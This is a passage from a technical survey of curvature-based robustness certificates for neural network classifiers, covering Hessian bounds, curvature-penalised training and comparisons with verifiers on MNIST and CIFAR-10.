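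A robustness certificate needs only the lower end of this range, because upward curvature can't make the margin shrink faster. In the earlier example with margin 1 and slope 0.5, using $K = 0.25$ instead of 0.5 raises the closed-form radius from 1.24 to 1.46.

The range is also as narrow as possible here. The two weight vectors point in different directions, so some inputs have $z_1 = 0$ and arbitrarily large $z_2$, and the curvature there comes arbitrarily close to 0.5. In larger networks, the units usually cannot all reach their extremes at the same input, so the range is wider than necessary. For example, two units with identical input weights and biases but opposite output weights cancel at every input, yet with softplus and input weights of length 1 the method gives a range from −0.25 to 0.25.

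Within a small ball around an image, each $z_r$ stays in an interval, which can narrow the range of the activation's second derivative. Singla and Feizi report that using these local ranges for an ordinarily trained sigmoid network on MNIST raised the mean certificate from 0.50 to 0.58 and certified accuracy at a 2-norm radius of 0.5 from 54.2% to 58.1%. But the procedure they describe starts with a ball whose radius is the global certificate and keeps the search inside it. A certificate found this way cannot exceed the global one, so either their program differs from the description or the gains are not proven. They found no significant improvement from local ranges for deeper networks.

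### Deeper networks and growth with depth

With more than one hidden layer, $B_l$ and $F_l$ also depend on the input, through the slopes of the activations. Singla and Feizi bound each factor separately. Let $\mu$ be the activation's largest slope and $h$ the largest absolute value of its second derivative. Then

$$\|\nabla^2 g_j(x)\|_2 \leq h \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} r_l^2\, \max_k S_{l,k} .$$

The number $r_l$ is the layer-product bound for $B_l$, that is, $\mu^{l-1}\|W_l\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2$. The vector $S_l$ bounds the entries of $F_l$. It is the product

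$$S_l = \mu^{N-1-l}\, |w_c - w_j|\, |W_{N-1}| \cdots |W_{l+1}| ,$$

where the bars replace every weight with its absolute value.

For the network with two hidden units, $\|W_1\|_2^2 = 1.6$ and the largest entry of $|w_c - w_j|$ is 2. The formula gives $0.25 \times 1.6 \times 2 = 0.8$, compared with 0.5 from the eigenvalues of $P$ and $N$. Now insert a second hidden layer with the weights

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|W_2\|_2^2 = 2 .$$

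For the first hidden layer, $r_1^2 = 1.6$ and $S_1 = (3, 3)$. For the second, $r_2^2 = 3.2$ and $S_2 = (2, 1)$. The bound is $0.25 \times (1.6 \times 3 + 3.2 \times 2) = 2.8$, which is 3.5 times the value without the extra layer.

Part of this increase comes from discarding signs. The derivative of the logit difference with respect to the first unit's output is $2s_1 - s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are slopes between 0 and 1 in the second hidden layer. It therefore lies between −1 and 2, but the product of absolute values gives a bound of 3 on its magnitude.

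This loss is much larger in wide layers. For example, a layer of 1,024 units with random Gaussian weights of variance 1/1024 has a spectral norm of about 2, but multiplying by the absolute values of its weights enlarges the entries of $S_l$ by a factor of about 26.

The squared factor $r_l^2$ makes growth with depth worse. If the layer-product bound for the first few layers is 100 times too large, the curvature bound can be 10,000 times too large. In a network with three hidden layers, doubling all four weight matrices multiplies the layer-product slope bound by 16 and the curvature term of the last hidden layer by 128.

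Singla and Feizi tested how loose the bound is in practice by comparing it with the largest Hessian eigenvalue they found at MNIST test images. They averaged both numbers over the pairs of correct and runner-up classes that occur in at least 100 images. All the networks in the table have 1,024 units per hidden layer and were trained on adversarial examples, with or without a small penalty on $K$.

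| Activation, hidden layers | Found, no penalty | Bound, no penalty | Found, penalty | Bound, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 1 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Sigmoid, 2 | 19 | 3,295 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Sigmoid, 3 | 87 | 343,582 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| Tanh, 1 | 13 | 108 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Tanh, 2 | 134 | 17,768 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Tanh, 3 | 914 | 37 million | 1.9 | 12.2 |

Without the penalty, the ratio of the bound to the curvature found rises from about 10 to about 4,000 for sigmoid networks and 40,000 for tanh networks. (A plot in the same paper shows a ratio of about 15,400 for a sigmoid network with three hidden layers, probably from a different training run.) With the penalty, the ratio is between 2 and 6.5. These ratios may overstate how loose the bound is, because the true maximum curvature could lie away from the test images.

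For deep networks trained without the penalty, the curvature bounds are too large to be useful. With $K = 343{,}582$ and a margin of 10, the closed-form certified radius is at most 0.008, even where the slope is zero. After training with the penalty, the remaining looseness matters much less. A bound that is six times too large shrinks the closed-form radius by a factor of at most $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$.

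The penalty also lowered the curvature found at the test images, by a factor of about 50 in the deepest sigmoid network. It therefore changed the functions themselves as well as tightening the bound.

### Combining the slopes and curvatures of layers

Entesari and colleagues avoid writing out the Hessian. They treat a network as a chain of functions and ask how the curvature of a chain depends on its links. Suppose an inner function $\varphi$ has slope at most $L_\varphi$ and curvature at most $K_\varphi$, and an outer function $\psi$ has the limits $L_\psi$ and $K_\psi$. In the 2-norm, the composition $\psi(\varphi(x))$ has curvature at most

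$$L_\psi K_\varphi + K_\psi L_\varphi^2 .$$

The proof needs only first derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivative of the composition at $x$ is $D\psi(\varphi(x))\,D\varphi(x)$. Moving from $x$ to $y$ changes both factors, so one can change them one at a time:

$$D\psi(\varphi(x))\,\big[D\varphi(x) - D\varphi(y)\big] + \big[D\psi(\varphi(x)) - D\psi(\varphi(y))\big]\,D\varphi(y) .$$

In the first term, the outer slope is at most $L_\psi$ and the bracket is at most $K_\varphi\|x-y\|_2$. In the second term, the inputs to $\psi$ differ by at most $L_\varphi\|x-y\|_2$, so the bracket is at most $K_\psi L_\varphi\|x-y\|_2$. The inner slope is at most $L_\varphi$, which gives the second factor of $L_\varphi$.

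A program applies the rule from the first layer to the last, keeping one slope bound and one curvature bound for the layers covered so far. The slope bounds come from LipLT instead of the layer product. The rule also uses spectral norms where the earlier bound multiplies absolute values, so it avoids the factor of 26 in the random layer above.

This makes little difference in tiny networks. For the softplus network with one hidden layer, the compositional bound is 0.71, between the 0.5 from the eigenvalue method and the 0.8 from the recursive formula. With the second hidden layer, it is 2.79, almost the same as the earlier 2.8. Entesari and colleagues compared the two bounds on a six-layer MNIST network trained for low curvature. They used each bound in the CRC optimization, changing only $K$. Their plots show larger certified radii with the compositional bound, but the paper does not report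 the average improvement.

The method also covers more architectures. The skip connection in a residual block adds no curvature because it is linear. Convolutions are linear too, and Singla and Feizi note that their formula applies once each convolution is written as a matrix. Entesari and colleagues object that such matrices are prohibitively large, whereas their own rule needs only norms that can be computed directly from the convolution.

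#### Fixing one of the two points

The closed-form certificate needs only an anchored constant, which fixes one of the two compared points at the input. For a function $f$ of one variable, the anchored constant at $x$ is the largest value of

$$\frac{|f(y) - f(x)|}{|y - x|}$$

over all other points $y$. Tanh has a global constant of 1. At $x = 2$, where the function is almost flat, the steepest line from its graph at $x$ to any other point of the graph has a slope of less than 0.582. For curvature, the relevant function is the derivative of tanh. Its anchored constant at $x = 2$ is about 0.50, compared with a global constant of 0.77.

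The anchored version of the compositional rule replaces one factor of $L_\varphi$ with the exact slope of $\varphi$ at the input and the other with an anchored constant. It also anchors $K_\varphi$ and $K_\psi$. The outer slope $L_\psi$ stays global because the proof requires a bound on it at the perturbed point, which could be anywhere.

Entesari and colleagues averaged the anchored bounds over the MNIST test images for fully connected networks of different depths. They describe the improvement over global bounds as significant for both slope and curvature, but again show it only in plots. The anchored bounds take more computation because they must be computed for each image, whereas a global bound is computed only once per network and pair of classes.

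CRC cannot use an anchored constant because its inner problem has to be convex at every point the solver might visit, which requires a bound on the Hessian at those points too. In the tanh example, the second derivative reaches 0.77 near $y = -0.66$, although the constant anchored at 2 is 0.50.

### Networks with limited slopes

If no layer can stretch distances, every slope bound in the compositional rule is at most 1, and the network's curvature bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. The network's bound then grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

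Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive a bound of this kind for control problems. A Lyapunov function resembles an energy, and showing that it keeps decreasing proves that a controlled system settles down. They represent it with a network whose hidden layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For orthogonal layers, a Lipschitz limit of $\gamma$ on the whole network and $N$ weight matrices, the Hessian norm is at most

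$$\gamma^{3/2}\, h\,(N-1) .$$

With tanh and $\gamma = 1$, the curvature bound is 0.77 for one hidden layer and 3.08 for four. The paper also bounds third derivatives for use in a verifier.

Wei and colleagues compared this bound with Singla and Feizi's bound on ordinary fully connected networks. Both kinds of network had two inputs, 16 tanh units per hidden layer and two to five layers, with 20 random initializations for each depth. The bound for ordinary networks grew much faster with depth.

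The comparison changes both the weights and the formula, so it does not show how much each contributes. Even for orthogonal layers, Singla and Feizi's formula would grow exponentially with depth because it uses absolute values. In a random 16-by-16 orthogonal matrix, the absolute values in a column add up to about 3.2, so each extra layer would multiply $S_l$ by roughly that factor. The networks were also untrained, and training can change weight norms a great deal.

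Wei and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the slopes restricts which functions a network can represent. They accept this partly because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant preserves its guarantee. Scaling a classifier's scores also leaves its decisions unchanged, but a limit on the slope still rules out sharp transitions between classes relative to the margin.

### ReLU and the cost of smoothness

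A ReLU unit has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs. Two inputs on opposite sides of zero can be arbitrarily close, so no finite $K$ bounds the change in slope per unit of distance. Smoothing the corner makes the bound finite, but it can still be large. The function $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta v})$ approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows, and its largest second derivative is $\beta/4$. At $\beta = 10$, the value Hein and Andriushchenko used, this is 2.5, ten times the value for ordinary softplus ($\beta = 1$).

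Complete verifiers based on mixed-integer programming depend on the piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks. Entesari and colleagues point out that networks with smooth activations lack this structure, which makes the exact distance to the decision boundary effectively intractable to compute.

Smooth networks may also do worse with methods designed for ReLU. Singla and Feizi trained both smooth and ReLU networks with CROWN-IBP, which uses output bounds from interval arithmetic and bound propagation during training. The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST at two 2-norm radii.

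| Hidden layers | Softplus, 0.5 | ReLU, 0.5 | Softplus, 1.58 | ReLU, 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 91.4% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 90.7% | 42.1% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 90.5% | 41.3% | 43.8% |

Softplus does between 2 and 3 percentage points worse throughout. The difference could come from looser bounds on softplus units rather than from less robust networks, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

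#### A quadratic bound for one ReLU layer

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi replace the curvature bound with a quadratic function that stays below the logit difference throughout a ball. They first compute the interval that each unit's input $v$ can cover in the ball. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, then within it

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v(v+1) \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{4}(v+1)^2 .$$

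Both curves match ReLU at −1 and 1. At $v = 0$, the upper curve equals 0.25, while the straight line that bound propagation would use equals 0.5.

Units with a positive output weight difference get the lower curve, and units with a negative one get the upper curve. Since every $v$ is a linear function of the pixels, adding up the curves gives one quadratic function of the image. The certifier finds the shortest perturbation that brings this function to zero. The S-lemma allows this problem to be solved exactly, even though it is not convex.

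The quadratic function is a valid lower bound only inside the ball, so a binary search looks for the largest ball that works. If the distance to the quadratic's zero set exceeds the ball's radius, the whole ball is safe and the search tries a larger one. (The paper prints the two cases of this search the wrong way round.)

Singla and Feizi tested the quadratic method on 150 correctly classified MNIST images, using an ordinarily trained network with 1,024 hidden units. The mean certificate was 0.59 against the runner-up class, compared with 0.50 for CROWN-Ada, which propagates linear bounds through the network. It was 1.05 against the least likely class, compared with 0.86 for CROWN-Ada. The quadratic method took 2 to 4 seconds per image and CROWN-Ada took about 0.2, but the implementations differ too much for a fair comparison of speed.

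The method does not extend easily to deeper networks. The inputs to a second hidden layer are not linear in the pixels, so substituting one quadratic bound into another gives a polynomial of degree four, to which the S-lemma does not apply.

### Smoothing with noise

Randomized smoothing gives a curvature bound for any classifier, including one built from ReLU units or one whose output jumps. Let $I(x)$ be 1 where the original classifier predicts class $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed classifier uses the probability of class $c$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$:

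$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[I(x + \tau\epsilon)\big] .$$

Singla and Feizi prove that every eigenvalue of the Hessian of $p$ lies between $-1/\tau^2$ and $1/\tau^2$. The proof never differentiates the classifier. Writing the average as an integral puts all the dependence on $x$ into the Gaussian density, which is smooth. If $\epsilon_v$ is the noise component along a unit vector $v$, the curvature of $p$ in that direction is

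$$v^\top \nabla^2 p(x)\, v = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I(x+\tau\epsilon)\,(\epsilon_v^2 - 1)\big] .$$

Since $I$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon_v^2$ averages 1, the expectation lies between −1 and 1. The best possible constant is about half as large. The expectation reaches its maximum of 0.48 when $I$ is 1 where $|\epsilon_v| > 1$ and 0 elsewhere, and its minimum of −0.48 when these two values are swapped.

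However, this bound gives a weak certificate. In the earlier smoothing example, class $c$ has probability 0.99, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the gradient is zero. The probability has to fall by 0.49 before the class can lose its majority. The closed form gives a radius of 0.99 with $K = 1$ and 1.42 with $K = 0.48$, while the certificate of Levine and colleagues gives about 2.58.

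## Training networks to have small curvature bounds

Ordinary training leaves deep networks with curvature bounds far too large for a useful certificate, so the training objective has to make the bound small. Some methods penalize an estimate of the curvature at the training images. This is quick and works on large networks, but it gives no certificate. Others penalize the proven bound $K$, which the certificate then uses.

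### Penalties on estimated curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduces the curvature of its loss. To test whether lower curvature causes the resulting robustness or merely accompanies it, they developed CURE, a penalty on curvature, and used it to train networks without adversarial examples.

A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, the Hessian of the loss. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so $H$ has over nine million entries. But the sum equals the average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random Gaussian vectors $z$, and two gradients are enough to estimate $Hz$:

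$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}(x+hz) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)}{h}.$$

Averaging over many directions would still be slow, and only a few eigenvalues are large. CURE therefore uses a single direction, the sign of each entry of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The loss usually bends strongly in that direction. Leaving out the constant $h$, the penalty is

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(x+hz) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

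The step $h$ must not be too small. A ReLU network's scores have zero Hessian at almost every input, so a step that is too short misses the nearby kinks.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after an attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. The figures for adversarial training come from an earlier paper.

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet | Attacked, ResNet-18 | Attacked, WideResNet |
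|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Lower curvature thus accounts for much but not all of the robustness that adversarial training gives. CURE needs two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for adversarial training with a strong attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 40 and 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%.

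None of these figures is certified. CURE compares the gradients at two points, and the curvature can be large between them. For example, $\sin(2\pi t/h)$ has the same slope at $t = 0$ and $t = h$, so the penalty at $t = 0$ is zero, but the curvature in between reaches $4\pi^2/h^2$. A ReLU network has no finite curvature bound.

Two other approaches lower curvature through the choice of activation function. According to *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), such functions largely prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on test images while still rising on training images. Srinivas and colleagues (2022) combined a shifted softplus function with batch normalization that has a limited Lipschitz constant. Entesari and colleagues say this design caps the curvature and improves robustness empirically, but neither this result nor the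 one on overfitting is a certified accuracy.

### Curvature-based Robust Training

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi train on the proven bound. Their method, Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT), minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta^*) + \gamma K,$$

where $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation of length up to $\rho$, $K$ is the curvature bound for the correct class against the runner-up, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty.

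For deep networks, $K$ consists of absolute values, matrix products and spectral norms. Standard software could differentiate the first two, and Singla and Feizi added a rule for the third. If $v$ is the unit vector that a matrix $W$ stretches most, and $Wv = \|W\|_2\,u$, then the gradient of $\|W\|_2$ with respect to the weights is $uv^\top$. For the earlier network whose two hidden units have input weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, this gives

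$$u = \begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}0.89\\0.45\end{pmatrix}, \qquad uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.63 & 0.32\\ 0.63 & 0.32\end{pmatrix}.$$

Lowering the first weight of either unit by 0.01 therefore lowers the norm by about 0.006. Power iteration finds $u$ and $v$, starting from the vectors from the previous update, as in Lipschitz-margin training.

#### Finding the worst perturbation

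Ordinary adversarial training relies on an attack that may miss the worst perturbation. CRT instead uses the curvature bound to search for it, with a dual problem much like the one behind the CRC certificate:

$$\max_{\eta \geq K}\; \min_\delta \Big[\, g_j(x+\delta) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(\|\delta\|_2^2 - \rho^2\big) \Big].$$

The inner objective is convex because its Hessian has no eigenvalue below $\eta - K$. A larger multiplier $\eta$ keeps the minimizer $\delta^*$ closer to the input, so one can search by bisection for a multiplier at which $\delta^*$ has length exactly $\rho$. If the search finds one, $\delta^*$ is provably the worst perturbation in the ball. The second term is zero at $\delta^*$ and at most zero for any other $\delta$ in the ball, so $g_j(x+\delta)$ cannot be smaller than $g_j(x+\delta^*)$.

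The earlier function falls as $1 - 0.5t - 0.5t^2$ along one direction and has curvature $-1$ in every direction. For $\rho = 0.5$, the multiplier $\eta = 2$ puts the minimizer at distance 0.5, where the logit difference is 0.625, the lowest value in the ball.

The search is certain to succeed if the slope at the input exceeds $2K\rho$, so it depends on a small $K$. Without a curvature penalty, it succeeded on MNIST with $\rho = 0.5$ for 5% of the images in a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and for none in the deeper networks. With the largest penalties Singla and Feizi tried, it succeeded for every image. The search also takes far more computation than an ordinary attack, because the published algorithm tries 30 multipliers with up to 20 gradient steps each, or up to 600 gradients per image.

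#### Results at a radius of 0.5

The table separates the two parts of CRT. It shows certified accuracy on MNIST at a 2-norm radius of 0.5 for sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. The penalty weight is 0.01 wherever the penalty is used.

| Hidden layers | Ordinary training | Penalty alone | Worst perturbations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 83.5% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
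| 2 | 0.0% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 89.6% | 0.0% | 93.4% |

Training on worst-case perturbations provides nearly all of the benefit in networks with one hidden layer, but none in deeper networks unless the penalty is added. The certificates depend on $K$, which is very large in these deeper networks, and the search for $\delta^*$ also fails. When $\eta$ has to exceed 343,582, the minimizer stays very close to the input, so the network trains on almost unperturbed images. With three hidden layers, its accuracy under attack was 83.0%, about the same as the 83.3% after ordinary training.

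A network with zero certified accuracy is not necessarily fragile. Networks with two or three hidden layers trained against projected gradient descent kept more than 96% accuracy under attack, but CRC certified none of their predictions at this radius.

The penalty lowered clean accuracy only slightly. With three hidden layers, it was 98.4% after ordinary training, 97.4% with the penalty alone and 97.8% with both parts.

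Singla and Feizi also report mean certificates for 150 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly. With three hidden layers, the penalty alone raised the mean from 0.005 to 1.05, and adding worst perturbations gave 1.06. With one hidden layer, the corresponding means were 0.49, 0.85 and 1.55. They define certified accuracy over the test images, and a figure such as 69.79% could not come from only 150 images because each would count for two thirds of a percentage point.

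By default, both measures consider only the runner-up class. This is a serious limitation, because a proof for an image has to cover all nine other classes, and one of them can be closer than the runner-up. In the one-hidden-layer CRT network, the mean certificate was 1.55 against the runner-up, 2.00 against a random class and 2.41 against the least likely one, so the runner-up is usually the closest. The true certified accuracies may still be somewhat lower than the reported ones.

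#### Results at a radius of 1.58

At the larger radius, Singla and Feizi compared CRT with CROWN-IBP and COAP, two methods that train on output bounds from a verifier. COAP uses a convex relaxation of the ReLU units. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on MNIST. The CRT networks use softplus and the others use ReLU.

| Hidden layers | CRT | CROWN-IBP | COAP |
|---|---|---|---|
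| 1 | 98.68% / 69.79% | 89.49% / 44.96% | 89.33% / 44.29% |
| 2 | 97.43% / 57.78% | 87.77% / 44.74% | 89.12% / 44.21% |
| 3 | 95.60% / 53.19% | 84.40% / 43.83% | 90.17% / 44.66% |

CRT did better on both measures at every depth, but its certified accuracy fell by 17 percentage points as the number of hidden layers rose from one to three. (The paper counts weight matrices, so it calls these networks two, three and four layers deep.)

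The deeper networks also needed larger penalties, which lowered clean accuracy. With three hidden layers, a penalty weight of 0.01 gave a clean accuracy of 97.8% and a certified accuracy of only 6.3%. Increasing the weight to 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 raised certified accuracy to 29.6%, 44.4% and 53.2%, while clean accuracy fell to 95.6%. Certified accuracy was still rising at the largest weight, so CRT may be able to exceed 53.2% at this depth.

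The advantage was smaller on Fashion-MNIST. CRT certified 54.4%, 53.4% and 49.6% of the images at the three depths, and CROWN-IBP certified between 48.1% and 48.7%.

#### Whether the baselines suited the 2-norm

The baselines were probably a poor match for this test. Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit, which suits the maximum norm better than the 2-norm, because a maximum-norm ball is a box. Suppose a layer has 784 units whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A perturbation of 2-norm $\rho$ changes the inputs to these units by a vector of length at most $\rho$, but the box formed by their ranges has corners $28\rho$ from its center. The next layer's bounds have to cover those corners.

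CROWN-IBP also uses linear bounds, which reduce this loss, and COAP does not rely on plain intervals. Singla and Feizi's overview of methods lists the original 2017 version of COAP under the maximum norm only, but they ran a 2018 successor. At a radius of 0.5, both baselines kept clean accuracies of about 98.7% or more, and CRT led by only 3 to 4 points in certified accuracy. At a radius of 1.58, the baselines lost roughly ten points of clean accuracy, which suggests that their bounds had become too loose for training.

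Lipschitz-based training is a fairer comparison because it was designed for the 2-norm. The best of the Lipschitz-trained MNIST networks compared earlier, by Fazlyab and colleagues, had a certified accuracy of 63.4% at this radius. CRT reaches 69.8% with one hidden layer, and its clean accuracy is more than two points higher than theirs, but its deeper networks have lower certified accuracy than the Fazlyab network. CRT's figures cover only the runner-up class, so its 6-point lead is less certain.

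Singla and Feizi also compared CRT with randomized smoothing at a radius of 0.5, this time with both methods considering only the runner-up class. The results were close when smoothing used the best of three noise levels for each network. For sigmoid networks, CRT led by 1.9 points with one hidden layer and 1.0 point with two, while smoothing led by 0.3 points with three. Smoothing needed 100,000 noisy samples per image.

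### Curvature penalties on CIFAR-10

Fully connected networks classify CIFAR-10 poorly. On this dataset, Singla and Feizi tested only the curvature penalty, without training on worst perturbations. In a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, the penalty raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from zero to 18.3%, with a clean accuracy of 50.3%.

Entesari and colleagues trained larger networks, including convolutional ones, with their compositional bound. They considered rewarding large certified radii directly, which their closed-form certificate allows, but this requires a separate calculation for every training image. They penalized the network's global curvature bound instead. The weight of the penalty rises while training accuracy is above a target of 60% and falls when it drops below, so the user chooses an accuracy to preserve instead of a penalty weight. (The printed update rule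 takes a minimum where it needs a maximum.)

They compared the penalty with their own runs of the Lipschitz-based method of Fazlyab and colleagues. They also added the penalty to SLL, a residual network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. All accuracies at the stated 2-norm radii are certified.

| Network | Training | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Fazlyab and colleagues | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
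| Convolutional | Curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected | Fazlyab and colleagues | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The curvature penalty improved every measure on the ordinary networks. On the 1-Lipschitz network, it lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised certified accuracy by 1.6 points at the smallest radius and 5.1 at the largest. A network that already has a tight slope bound benefits less from a curvature bound, and mostly at large radii.

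However, the baseline runs were weak. Fazlyab and colleagues' own paper reports 64.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 74.8% clean accuracy, well above both their method's figures in this table and the best curvature-penalty result. Differences in architecture and training settings may explain the gap. The table therefore doesn't establish that penalizing curvature is better than penalizing slope.

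Comparing two certificates for the same network gives better evidence that the training worked as intended. After training with the penalty, the fully connected network's curvature certificate was larger than its Lipschitz certificate at every test image. On MNIST, Entesari and colleagues compared bounds and radii but did not report certified accuracies.

### A smooth head on 1-Lipschitz features

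The curvature bound is tightest for networks with one hidden layer, but these are too weak to classify photographs well. Singla and Feizi (2022) got around this in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* by splitting the classifier into two parts. A deep convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 turns the image into 1,024 features, and a small head with one hidden layer of softplus units computes the class scores from them.

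Their certificate, CRC-Lip, applies CRC to the head alone. If CRC proves that the head's prediction is stable within distance $R$ of the image's features, then the whole network's prediction is stable within distance $R$ of the image, because changing the image by less than $R$ moves the features by less than $R$. Only the head has to be smooth, so the feature extractor can use MaxMin units, which have kinks. The feature extractor's depth also does not affect the curvature bound.

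Replacing the usual linear last layer with such a head gave high clean accuracy but often very small certificates. Singla and Feizi therefore trained the head as in CRT, penalizing its curvature bound, but applied the worst-case perturbations to the features instead of the image. This avoids running the extractor again at every step of the search for a perturbation. To train the extractor, they used the gradient at the perturbed features as if it were the gradient at the original features. They describe this as a shortcut that works well in practice.

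The baseline was the linear-head method from *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021). That paper also trains for larger certificates by subtracting a multiple of the certificate from the loss. Applying this term to all images penalized misclassified images too heavily and left the certificates of correctly classified images small, so the final version applies it only to images with a positive margin.

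The 2022 networks also have a new kind of pooling layer, which Singla and Feizi tested separately. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Convolutional layers | Linear head | New pooling | New pooling and smooth head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.7% / 60.1% | 77.5% / 62.2% | 79.4% / 67.1% |
| 21 | 77.5% / 63.3% | 77.6% / 63.3% | 79.1% / 66.5% |
| 41 | 71.3% / 55.7% | 70.2% / 54.2% | 78.4% / 65.5% |

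Most of the improvement came from the head and its training. The gains were larger at larger radii. With 21 layers, certified accuracy at radius 108/255 rose from 31.5% to 38.1%. The deepest networks gained the most, mainly because the linear-head versions got worse with depth. Even with the new head, the shallowest network had the best certified accuracy.

Within this design, certified robustness and clean accuracy both rose at every depth. Clean accuracy is still much lower than in unrestricted networks. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the CURE experiments had a clean accuracy of 94.9%, about 15 points more than the best network of this design.

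To keep the certificates valid, Singla and Feizi divided each one by an estimate of the extractor's Lipschitz constant, because their convolutions are only approximately orthogonal. They also set the certificate to zero whenever the solver stopped with a gradient above $10^{-6}$.

CRC solves a separate optimization problem for each rival class. On CIFAR-100, solving all 99 took too long, so Singla and Feizi checked only the ten classes with the highest scores. For a 21-layer network, clean accuracy rose from 47.4% to 51.8% and certified accuracy from 34.0% to 38.5%. These certificates are incomplete because the calculation does not rule out the other 90 classes, though their lower scores mean they probably rarely matter.

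None of these papers trains a curvature-certified network on ImageNet, whereas LipNeXt has reached that scale with only a Lipschitz bound. A smooth head could in principle be added to a similarly large 1-Lipschitz network, but because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, a full CRC certificate would require solving 999 optimization problems per image. The closed-form certificate would need only the head's gradient for each competing class, but it would give a smaller radius for some images.

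## How tight the certificates are compared with verification

Certified accuracy depends both on how robust a network is and on how much of that robustness a proof method can establish. Comparing proof methods alone requires using the same network, images, norm and radius. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the certified accuracy of any sound method. Running time also matters, because a complete verifier with unlimited time would reach the true robust accuracy of any network.

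### How verifiers treat a fixed network

A verifier looks for the smallest value of each logit difference in the ball around an input. The network is linear apart from its ReLU units, so verifiers differ mainly in how they handle unstable units, whose input can be positive or negative within the ball.

An exact solver gives each unstable unit a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints

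$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq v, \qquad y \leq ua, \qquad y \leq v - l(1-a)$$

force the output $y$ to equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$. With $a = 1$ they leave only $y = v$, and with $a = 0$ only $y = 0$. A mixed-integer solver searches over the combinations, and $k$ unstable units can have $2^k$ of them. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the task into a linear program, which is much easier to solve but gives only a lower bound.

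Bound propagation gets a similar relaxation without calling a solver. It replaces each unstable ReLU with a line above or below it and substitutes one layer at a time, from the logit difference back to the pixels. This gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the logit difference in the ball, and Hölder's inequality gives its minimum there. A line below the ReLU may have any slope from 0 to 1, and the verifier α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent. *Verified SHAP* (2026) calls bound propagation a key ingredient of state-of-the-art verifiers.

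β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, splitting unstable units into "on" and "off" cases. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that rule out some combinations of values the network cannot produce.

Semidefinite relaxation introduces extra variables for products of unit values and requires a matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues. It can therefore represent the sum of squares that defines a 2-norm ball, which bounds on single units cannot represent. The computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of units.

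A Lipschitz certificate needs none of this work for individual images once the constant is known.

### Nine networks under 2-norm perturbations

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on nine ReLU networks, using the first 200 test images. A standard iterative attack gave the upper bound on robust accuracy. The paper's verifier, also called SDP-CROWN, builds a semidefinite bound into α-CROWN. The Lipschitz baseline multiplied the layers' Lipschitz constants, but used the difference of two rows of the last weight matrix in place of the full matrix, which gave a separate constant for each pair of classes.

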